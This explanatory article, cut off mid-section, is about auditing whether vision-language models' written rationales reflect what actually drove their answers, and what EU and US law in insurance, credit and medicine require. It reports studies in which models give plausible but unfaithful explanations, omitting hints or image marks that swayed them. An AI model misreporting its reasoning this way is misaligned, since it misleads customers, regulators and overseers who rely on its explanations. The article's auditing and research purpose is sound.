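# Auditing the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers, and what finance, medicine and insurance require of them

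## What is being audited: an answer, its stated reason and its cause

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a photograph, for example, and most VLMs will also write a reason for the answer on request. A lender, hospital or insurer that relies on the answer may pass the reason on to a customer, doctor or regulator, and any of these people may want to know whether it is the real reason. An outside audit of explanations is an attempt to find out, made by someone who neither built nor operates the system, such as a regulator, an examiner, a hired assessor or a researcher.

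In an invented example, a home insurer uses a VLM licensed from a vendor. The insurer gives the model a photograph of a customer's roof and asks whether to renew the policy, and the model recommends non-renewal. The insurer's software then prompts it for a reason, and the model writes "missing shingles". Both outputs go into the customer's file. The file does not establish whether any shingles are missing, or whether the model would have made a different recommendation if they had all been in place.

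### How the model writes an answer and then a reason

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on VLMs, describes them as having a visual encoder, a language model and a connector between the two. The encoder typically cuts the photograph into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the connector in Qwen3-VL, a family of models anyone can download, as a small network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". A token is the unit a language model works in, usually a word or part of a word. The roof therefore reaches the language model as a sequence of tokens, alongside the tokens of the question.

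The language model then writes its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has already written, a point that *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports, makes about models of this design. With $v$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the output:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i \mid v,q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

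The model's dependence on its earlier output matters to an auditor. When the insurer's software prompts the model for a reason, the input already includes the recommendation. The model computes which words are likely to follow, given the photograph, the word "non-renewal" and the question why. This is a second computation, and no step in it retrieves a log of the first. The words "missing shingles" came after the recommendation, so they cannot have caused it, though they may accurately describe what did.

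The computation that produces the explanation could pick up the same features of the photograph as the one that produced the answer, because the photograph is still in the input. But Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that this is not guaranteed, since the model could also build a likely story from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh gave small, text-only language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence reporting that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In three models this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when the prompt asked for a reason, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases. The computation behind the explanation may have ignored the expert's sentence or used it without naming it, and Eftekharizadeh's measurements inside the models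 did not settle which.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers suspect that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add in its own way. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), other researchers ask whether further training could make a model's explanations match its computations.

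### Rationales, chains of thought and attribution maps

"Missing shingles" is a rationale, the text a model gives as the reason for its answer. Here the model wrote the rationale after the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) abbreviates this order as IQ → aE, meaning that the model receives the image and question, then gives an answer, then an explanation.

In a chain of thought, the model writes reasoning text before its final answer (IQ → Ea). The text is then part of the input when the model produces its answer, so it can be part of the cause, but it need not be. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have led to a different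 answer. Researchers often overlook the possibility that the text is not part of the cause. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 rested a central claim on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Some systems learn to produce the answer and explanation together, which can make the two more consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses this arrangement alongside the other two orders. But an explanation can be consistent with an answer without describing what caused it. "Missing shingles" is consistent with "non-renewal" whatever produced the recommendation.

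An attribution map, unlike a written rationale, marks the parts of the image that supposedly drove the answer, as a heat map or a box. A separate method usually computes it from the model's internals. Some methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input; others use the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) argues for examining the internals because VLMs mention subtle visual influences less often than textual ones in their written rationales. But Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) note in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* that popular methods of both kinds can misrepresent the model. A map also can't separate features that occupy the same area. A bright patch over the missing shingles covers the moss growing between them too, so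 the map doesn't show which one affected the answer.

### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and everything else here depends on that distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. It can be one without the other, as four versions of the roof case show. In all four, the model recommends non-renewal.

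| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The model writes "missing shingles", and missing shingles drove the recommendation. | The model writes "missing shingles", and a date stamp in the corner of the photograph drove the recommendation. |
| **Implausible** | The model writes "the photograph is dark", and darkness drove the recommendation. | The model writes "the photograph is dark", and missing shingles drove the recommendation. |

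Within each row the rationale is identical, so someone who reads only the rationales can tell the rows apart but not the columns. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement to play no part in tests of faithfulness. If people could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they say, they would not need the explanation. The dark photograph in the left-hand column is a terrible reason to drop a customer, and an auditor should want that reason stated in writing.

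The case in the top right-hand cell is the dangerous one, and it has been observed. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a purple octagon, and it answered correctly. When they added marks to the image that pointed to the option "red", it answered red, and its explanation never mentioned the marks. They tested 50 such scenes, all of which the model had got right without the marks. With the marks, it chose the wrong option in 44, and in 40 of those its explanation left out the marks. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such explanations are persuasive partly because training rewards coherent and helpful text, and partly because language models tend to agree with the user.

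Testing whether people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't show whether the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

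They also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever turn up, since any explanation simplifies, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness in place of a yes or no. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer one such measure. A second model tries to predict how the first will answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

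$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Over 18 models and 7,000 pairs of text questions, explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap. They also did better than explanations that other models had written for the same answers, which suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains something another model's does not. These results are evidence against dismissing such explanations, but they are averages, so the customer with the roof can't tell from them whether the one explanation they were given is reliable. In the same experiments, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong prediction.

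### Necessary and sufficient causes

"Missing shingles caused the recommendation" can mean two things. The missing shingles were necessary if, for the same photograph with the shingles in place, the model would have recommended renewal. Lawyers would call them a but-for cause. They were sufficient if taking shingles off a roof that the model would otherwise pass is enough to produce non-renewal. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, restate the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions of both as probabilities. Let $x$ be missing shingles, $y$ non-renewal, and $x'$ and $y'$ their opposites:

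$$\text{nec}(x,y)=P(y'_{x'} \mid x,y) \qquad \text{suf}(x,y)=P(y_{x} \mid x',y')$$

The subscript means that someone intervenes to set the feature to that value. Necessity is the probability of renewal after someone restores the missing shingles on a rejected roof. Sufficiency is the probability of non-renewal after someone removes some shingles from an accepted roof that had all of them.

Watson and colleagues also define looser versions that count cases. Necessity then becomes the share of rejected roofs that have missing shingles. An insurer could truthfully report a high share without showing whether the shingles affected the decision about this customer. The share also depends on which photographs are counted, so whoever reports it should say which.

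An auditor can edit the shingles back into the photograph and see whether the recommendation changes. This tests whether the missing shingles were necessary for the recommendation, and it can badly mislead. Suppose the roof also has a sagging ridge, and either defect is enough for the model to make the same recommendation. Editing out one defect leaves the other, so the recommendation stays the same whichever one the auditor removes. A careless auditor would conclude that neither defect mattered, although the recommendation depended only on those two.

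Researchers can create this situation deliberately. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs pairs of image features in which either feature alone gives the same output as both, and holds that a good explanation should credit the two equally. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a review containing "amazing", "awesome", "horrible" and "awful", in which either word of praise cancels out either complaint and deleting any single word changes nothing. Philosophers met the difficulty much earlier. David Lewis's 1973 theory defined causation by what would have happened without the cause. It had trouble with preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Lewis eventually proposed a fairly radical revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

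A more practical solution is for the auditor to change features together. Repairing both defects reverses the recommendation, and so does adding either one to a sound roof. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) offers suitable definitions because they apply to sets of features. A set is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the average prediction close to the original while everything else varies, and necessary if averaging it out brings the prediction close to the model's baseline. On the two-defect roof, each defect is sufficient, and only the pair is necessary. But ten features have 1,023 combinations, so someone has to choose which to test.

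Ding and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful only if the features it cites were necessary for the answer. By that standard, "missing shingles" would fail on the two-defect roof, even though the missing shingles were enough on their own to produce the recommendation. A failed removal test is therefore a reason to test further before reporting that an explanation is unfaithful.

### Four claims to confirm

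"Is the explanation right?" is too vague a question to audit. In the roof case it could stand for any of these claims, and which of them the insurer must be able to defend depends partly on the law that applies to it:

1. Shingles are missing in the photograph.
2. The missing shingles caused the recommendation.
3. The rationale leaves out nothing important.
4. The explanation on file belongs to the system the insurer is using.

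Evidence about an answer, its stated reason or its cause is easily mistaken for evidence about one of the others. A method by He and colleagues breaks an explanation into separate visual details and has a second VLM check each against the image. In their leading example, a model says that a photograph shows noon, citing shadows from a sun at its peak. The right answer is afternoon, as a clock in the picture shows, and the explanation scores 0.50. This kind of check is good at catching details the model made up, but it does not show whether a detail that is in the picture affected the answer.

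Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be complete to be faithful. Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a few sentences can never describe everything that happens in a large network. They planted hints in text questions and had models answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was close to 90 percent in one small model. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was metadata or black squares, so repeated sampling does not always reveal an influence.

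It is safer for an auditor to keep the two claims separate, because a true but incomplete rationale can still mislead. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave their model a misleading text hint as well as the marks in the image, it chose the wrong option in 49 of the 50 scenes. Of those 49 explanations, 43 mentioned some influence, but only eight mentioned the marks. An auditor who accepted any admission would have missed the influence of the marks most of the time.

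The claim about the file is the easiest to forget. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A fresh run may therefore not reproduce what the customer received. The vendor may also have updated the model since, or the insurer may have used one model to make the recommendation and another to write the reason. To rule these out, an auditor needs to know which version of which model produced each output, and with what prompt and settings. A file that holds only a recommendation and the words "missing shingles" includes none of that.

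## European law on explaining automated decisions

If the customer with the roof lived in the European Union, two regulations would determine what the insurer had to explain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, adds duties for companies that supply or use AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Both include a right to an explanation, but only the GDPR, as the EU's highest court interprets it, clearly requires the explanation to describe what the system did.

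### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

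The word "solely" in Article 22 suggests that having an employee approve every recommendation would be enough to avoid the rule. European data protection authorities closed part of this gap in their guidelines. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, explains that the employee needs both the training and the authority to depart from what the machine suggests. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if someone really reviewed each case, even if they tended to defer to the machine.

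In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit agency. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Otherwise a borrower could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender would make the decision without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would know but could say that it had decided nothing.

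*SCHUFA* was about the probability that someone will pay their debts, so a court would have to extend it to cover a recommendation about a roof. That seems a short step if the insurer nearly always follows the model. Losing home insurance would probably count as a significant effect too, since the GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If an employee examines the photograph and reaches her own view, however, the customer probably loses the protection of Article 22 and the right to an explanation that goes with it. (US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether or not a machine was involved.)

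### The logic "actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the explanation at issue was easy to understand and apparently wrong. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

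A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what else the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

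The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because people could not readily understand either. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the Vienna court found that the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

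If a VLM based its recommendation on a date stamp, the explanation "missing shingles" does not describe what the insurer's system "actually" applied, however sensible it sounds. The GDPR therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. The case was about a credit score, and the Court did not consider models that write their own reasons, but its argument does not depend on the kind of model. An insurer that passes on a model's rationale without testing it doesn't know whether it has complied.

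The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. To answer this but-for question, the insurer would have to edit the photograph and rerun the model. For the two-defect roof, the correct answer would be that replacing the shingles would have changed nothing. That answer would be little help to the customer, who needs to hear about both defects.

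The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to check whether the decision was based on that information. The Court of Justice did not make this a condition. CK can demand a true account of the logic, but Article 15(1)(h) does not guarantee her everything she would need to test that account. A data protection authority is better placed to test it, because Article 58 of the GDPR empowers the authority to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks.

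### Trade secrets and the pending amendments

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to tell CK nothing further. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that makes this argument must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the interests must be weighed case by case.

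The home insurer therefore could not settle the matter by citing its vendor's confidentiality clause. But it might know very little about how the vendor's model works, and it can't hand over information it never obtained. An auditor should therefore find out early what information the contract entitles the insurer to request.

These rights could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and, separately, the AI Act. Only the AI Act amendments have become law. The German security firm usd reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the rest of the package is still going through the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Until then, the existing Articles 15 and 22 apply, as the Court has interpreted them.

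### Which uses are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its intended use or because it belongs to a regulated product. The uses listed in Annex III include, in Wendehorst and Dorffner's summary, assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Medical devices are covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. Software is high-risk under this route if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product.

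*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI omnibus, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Reed Smith writes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that the omnibus did not change the substance of Annex III and kept medical devices in the high-risk category.

| Use | Why it is high-risk | Main high-risk rules apply from | Does the AI Act's right to an explanation cover it? |
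|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Life and health insurance: risk assessment and pricing | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Annex I, through product law | 2 August 2028 | No, unless Annex III also lists the use |
| Home insurance | It is not high-risk | No date | No |

So the roof model falls outside the high-risk rules. The customer would have to rely on the GDPR, and the insurer's supervisor on insurance law, including an opinion on AI from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA. A VLM that reads scans may be subject to strict product rules, but the patient has no right under the AI Act to an explanation of what the model contributed to a diagnosis. Emergency triage is an exception because Annex III lists it.

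Even for uses on the list, under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This condition also covers further copies of the same model, according to the regulation's recitals. A lender could buy a credit-scoring VLM in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk rules applying, as long as nobody changes the design. If the system is intended for use by a public authority, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

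### Article 86: an explanation from the deployer

*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives the current wording of the right to an explanation. The right applies to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer bases on output from a system listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

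The deployer owes this explanation, so a rejected borrower asks the bank, not the company that built the model. The bank may owe it even when a person makes the decision. Suppose a loan officer reads a VLM's analysis of an applicant's payslips, weighs it against other evidence and refuses the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply, because the officer really made the decision, but Article 86 of the AI Act might. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 covers any use that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the outcome. Recital 171 of the Act is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, so the bank could argue that Article 86 does not cover this refusal.

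The bank might also argue that the system was not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not apply if the provider's system qualifies for this exemption. But they argue that a deployer that buys a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying it used the system only in a minor way, because otherwise deployers could escape the duty whenever they liked.

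Article 86 clearly requires an understandable explanation, but it is less clear whether the explanation must be faithful. The bank can describe the system's role by saying that the VLM recommended refusal and the officer agreed, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain if the officer simply followed the recommendation, since the bank may then have nothing to offer except the model's rationale. The "actually applied" requirement entered the GDPR right through interpretation, and Article 86 has not yet been interpreted in that way. A court might well import the requirement, because both provisions use the word "meaningful" and recital 171 expects the explanation to give people a basis for exercising their rights.

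Article 86 also does not apply to the extent that other EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides the same right. It is therefore mainly useful when a person made the decision with substantial help from a listed system.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The omnibus delayed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated Article 113, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general application date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that the omnibus left the general date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. On this reading, people have had the right under Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

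The amendment names only the three sections, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement in those terms. Some law firms summarize the delay more broadly. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for Annex III uses. Because Article 86 is an obligation on deployers of high-risk systems, a bank's lawyer could conclude from this summary that Article 86 is delayed too.

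The bank has better arguments in the text of the Act. Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed Section 1. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, so the classification rules aren't needed.

The exemption for existing systems is more awkward for the customer. Article 111 concerns whether "this Regulation" applies to the operators of older high-risk systems, and the Act counts deployers, such as banks, as operators. Any system a bank uses today was on the market before December 2027. Read literally, the exemption would therefore leave Article 86 in force with no system to apply to until then. The literal reading is a serious one, though a court might avoid its odd result by limiting the exemption to the product requirements, which are what the omnibus's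 recitals mostly discuss.

Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, but a customer who relied on it alone this year could lose. An auditor should record the date of the decision, the date the system reached the market and any later design changes, and should check whether the GDPR supports the same request. The AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them is in Article 26, which is part of the delayed Section 3. Until that duty applies, some people with a right to an explanation may not know that such a system was used.

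### What the deployer receives

Three articles of the AI Act are meant to help a bank find out what it needs to know to explain an automated decision. The omnibus delayed all three but did not amend them.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* lists the purposes of these records as identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The records could show that a model produced an output at a certain time. Article 12 is a documentation requirement, because it doesn't require the records to contain a reason for the output, let alone a correct one.

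Article 13 comes closer to requiring explanations. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could try to meet this requirement by stating that its VLM writes a rationale for every answer. The article does not expressly require the provider to show that those rationales are faithful, although a deployer that relied on misleading ones would hardly be interpreting the output correctly.

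Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, which a fluent rationale could easily make worse. An overseer who reads "income too low" and finds a low income on the payslip may feel that she has checked the decision, even though she hasn't checked whether the system based it on income. She has a good argument under Article 14 for faithful explanations, but the article does not define how faithful they must be.

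Many deployers will use a system that its provider built on another company's model. Article 25, as the omnibus amended it, requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. This requirement could matter more to an auditor than the duty to write instructions, because testing a rationale requires running the model. But Article 25 is also in Section 3, which has been delayed.

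### Who checks the provider's work

AI systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance usually go on sale without an outside check. Article 43 determines who assesses whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. According to the recitals to the omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can currently require a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to certify products. Providers of other Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. A credit-scoring VLM could therefore reach the market with its compliance documents in order, but without anyone outside the company having tested its rationales.

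Medical devices follow the assessment procedure in device law, which often involves a notified body. The AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure. The Commission may limit some of these requirements, including Articles 12, 13 and 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so the final rules on explaining a medical VLM's output are not yet settled.

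National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market. For banks and insurers, this authority is normally the financial supervisor (Article 74(6), in Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke, 2024, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*). These authorities can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. Under *Article 74*, they can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and have already tried testing and auditing with the provider's data and documents, without sufficient results.

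For a VLM, this order makes sense. The source code describes how the network runs, but what it has learned is in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Running the model on edited documents might show why it turned down an applicant, which reading the code would rarely do. Article 74 lets the authority obtain evidence, but the authority still has to work out whether an explanation is faithful.

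The omnibus strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office now has exclusive responsibility for many systems in which one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. This group would include a credit-scoring system that a VLM developer built on its own model and sold to banks, but not one that a bank built on another company's model. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order companies to give it access to such systems, explain them, and keep the data it needs. It can also appoint independent auditors.

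## Credit and banking: reasons for refusal and checks on models

A US bank that uses a VLM to help decide on loans has two duties that people often confuse. It must give every applicant it refuses the reasons for the refusal, and it must show its supervisors that it has its models under control. The first duty is binding law for lenders of every kind. The second rests mostly on guidance for banks, and since April 2026 the main guidance has excluded generative AI, including any VLM that writes text. A model could predict defaults very accurately and pass validation while the refusal letters gave applicants the wrong reasons.

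### What a lender owes the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under section 1002.9, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. *Reg B adverse action*, a BankersOnline forum post, reproduces the key paragraph, which requires the statement to be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that their score was too low. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the duty still applies if an employee reviews each case.

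The official commentary on this section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to a requirement of faithfulness. A lender must disclose a factor it used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A plausible reason that is only nearly right doesn't meet the requirement. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample letters, gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks. That lender must write "insufficient bank references" and may not simply tick the closest box on the form, "insufficient credit references".

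The rule does not require full faithfulness, however. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It also need not list every reason, and the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. But a lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. This seems a sensible compromise on completeness, since the lender can leave out only minor influences.

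For a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up, a lender can find the reasons by arithmetic. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points $s_j$ for each factor $j$ with the average $\bar{s}_j$ among applicants who only just passed, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls:

$$d_j=\bar{s}_j-s_j$$

In this invented example, the pass mark is 95.

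| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| Bank references | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Age of car | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 73 | 100 | 27 |

The lender would cite length of residence and bank references. Neither was a but-for cause by this measure, because the lender would still refuse if the applicant's points for only one of them were raised to the average. The total would be 87 with length of residence raised and 82 with bank references raised. Raising both would give 96, which passes. Both are still proper reasons under Regulation B, which is more lenient here than the necessity standard of Ding and colleagues.

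A VLM has no such table of points. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes, but a lender that copies the model's rationale into a refusal letter is relying on that rationale without using any method to find the principal reasons.

### A reason that reads well and is wrong

Suppose a man applies for a personal loan secured on his used van. The lender gives a VLM his application and a photograph of the van, and the model recommends refusal. When the lender's software prompts it for a reason, the model writes, "Value of collateral not sufficient: extensive rust on the side panels." The van is rusty, the reason is specific, and its first half closely matches a box on one of the CFPB's sample forms.

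But the van is parked outside a boarded-up shop. An examiner edits the photograph and reruns the model. It still recommends refusal when the rust is removed, but recommends approval when the rusty van is shown in an empty car park. On this evidence, the surroundings led to the refusal and the rust made no difference, so the letter is inaccurate even though what it says about the van is true. An accurate letter would use the line marked "other" and give a reason such as "surroundings of the vehicle in the photograph".

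The regulation requires the principal reasons for the refusal, and a feature that had no effect on the refusal can't be one of them. The lender might reply that the model did "consider" the rust, because the rust was in the photograph. If that were enough, anything in the input could serve as a reason, and the word "principal" would be meaningless.

The lender has a better argument if a loan officer made the decision, because the commentary then requires the reasons to relate to factors that the officer "actually reviewed". An officer who looks at the photograph and turns the man down because of the rust can honestly cite the rust, whatever affected the model. If the lender combines automated scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was inconclusive and the officer then refused. An auditor therefore has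 to find out where in the process the application failed. These rules are hard to apply to an officer who accepts whatever the model recommends, since she may have reviewed the rust without really deciding anything.

Timing can also make a reason inaccurate. A lender can tell applicants only that they have a right to ask for the reasons. A sample letter for this gives them 60 days to ask and promises an answer within another 30. Since the lender also has 30 days to send the original notice, the explanation can arrive up to 120 days after the complete application. If the lender prompts the model for a reason only after the request, the model might be a newer version than the one used for the decision.

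### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendment

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to understand fully. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick a reason from the sample forms if it wasn't the real one. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

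The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The warning about sample forms is still in Appendix C, and CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors federal regulations, showed it there on 24 August 2026. The commentary has no sentence equivalent to the point about complexity, so lenders have lost a clear statement of it. But the commentary makes no exception for opaque models either. A lender that argued for an exception would have to explain why a rule about the factors "actually considered or scored" should not apply when the lender doesn't know what those factors were.

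In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, mainly its rules on discrimination, with effect from 21 July. The amendment removed liability for disparate impact, under which a lender could break the rules with a neutral-looking policy that fell more heavily on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the duty to give accurate reasons, which was still in the commentary in late August.

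The amendment still matters for explanations. Boarded-up shops are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others, so a model that reacts to them could reject more applicants from particular racial groups without anyone intending it. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that favours tougher financial regulation, argues that AI models discriminate largely through such proxies and that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect it. Regulation B no longer provides that route, so a refusal letter is one of the few places where the influence of the boarded-up shop could be revealed, and it probably won't be if the letter gives the rust as the reason.

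### The bank's control of its models

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on models that they had used since 2011. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance is known as SR 26-2, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

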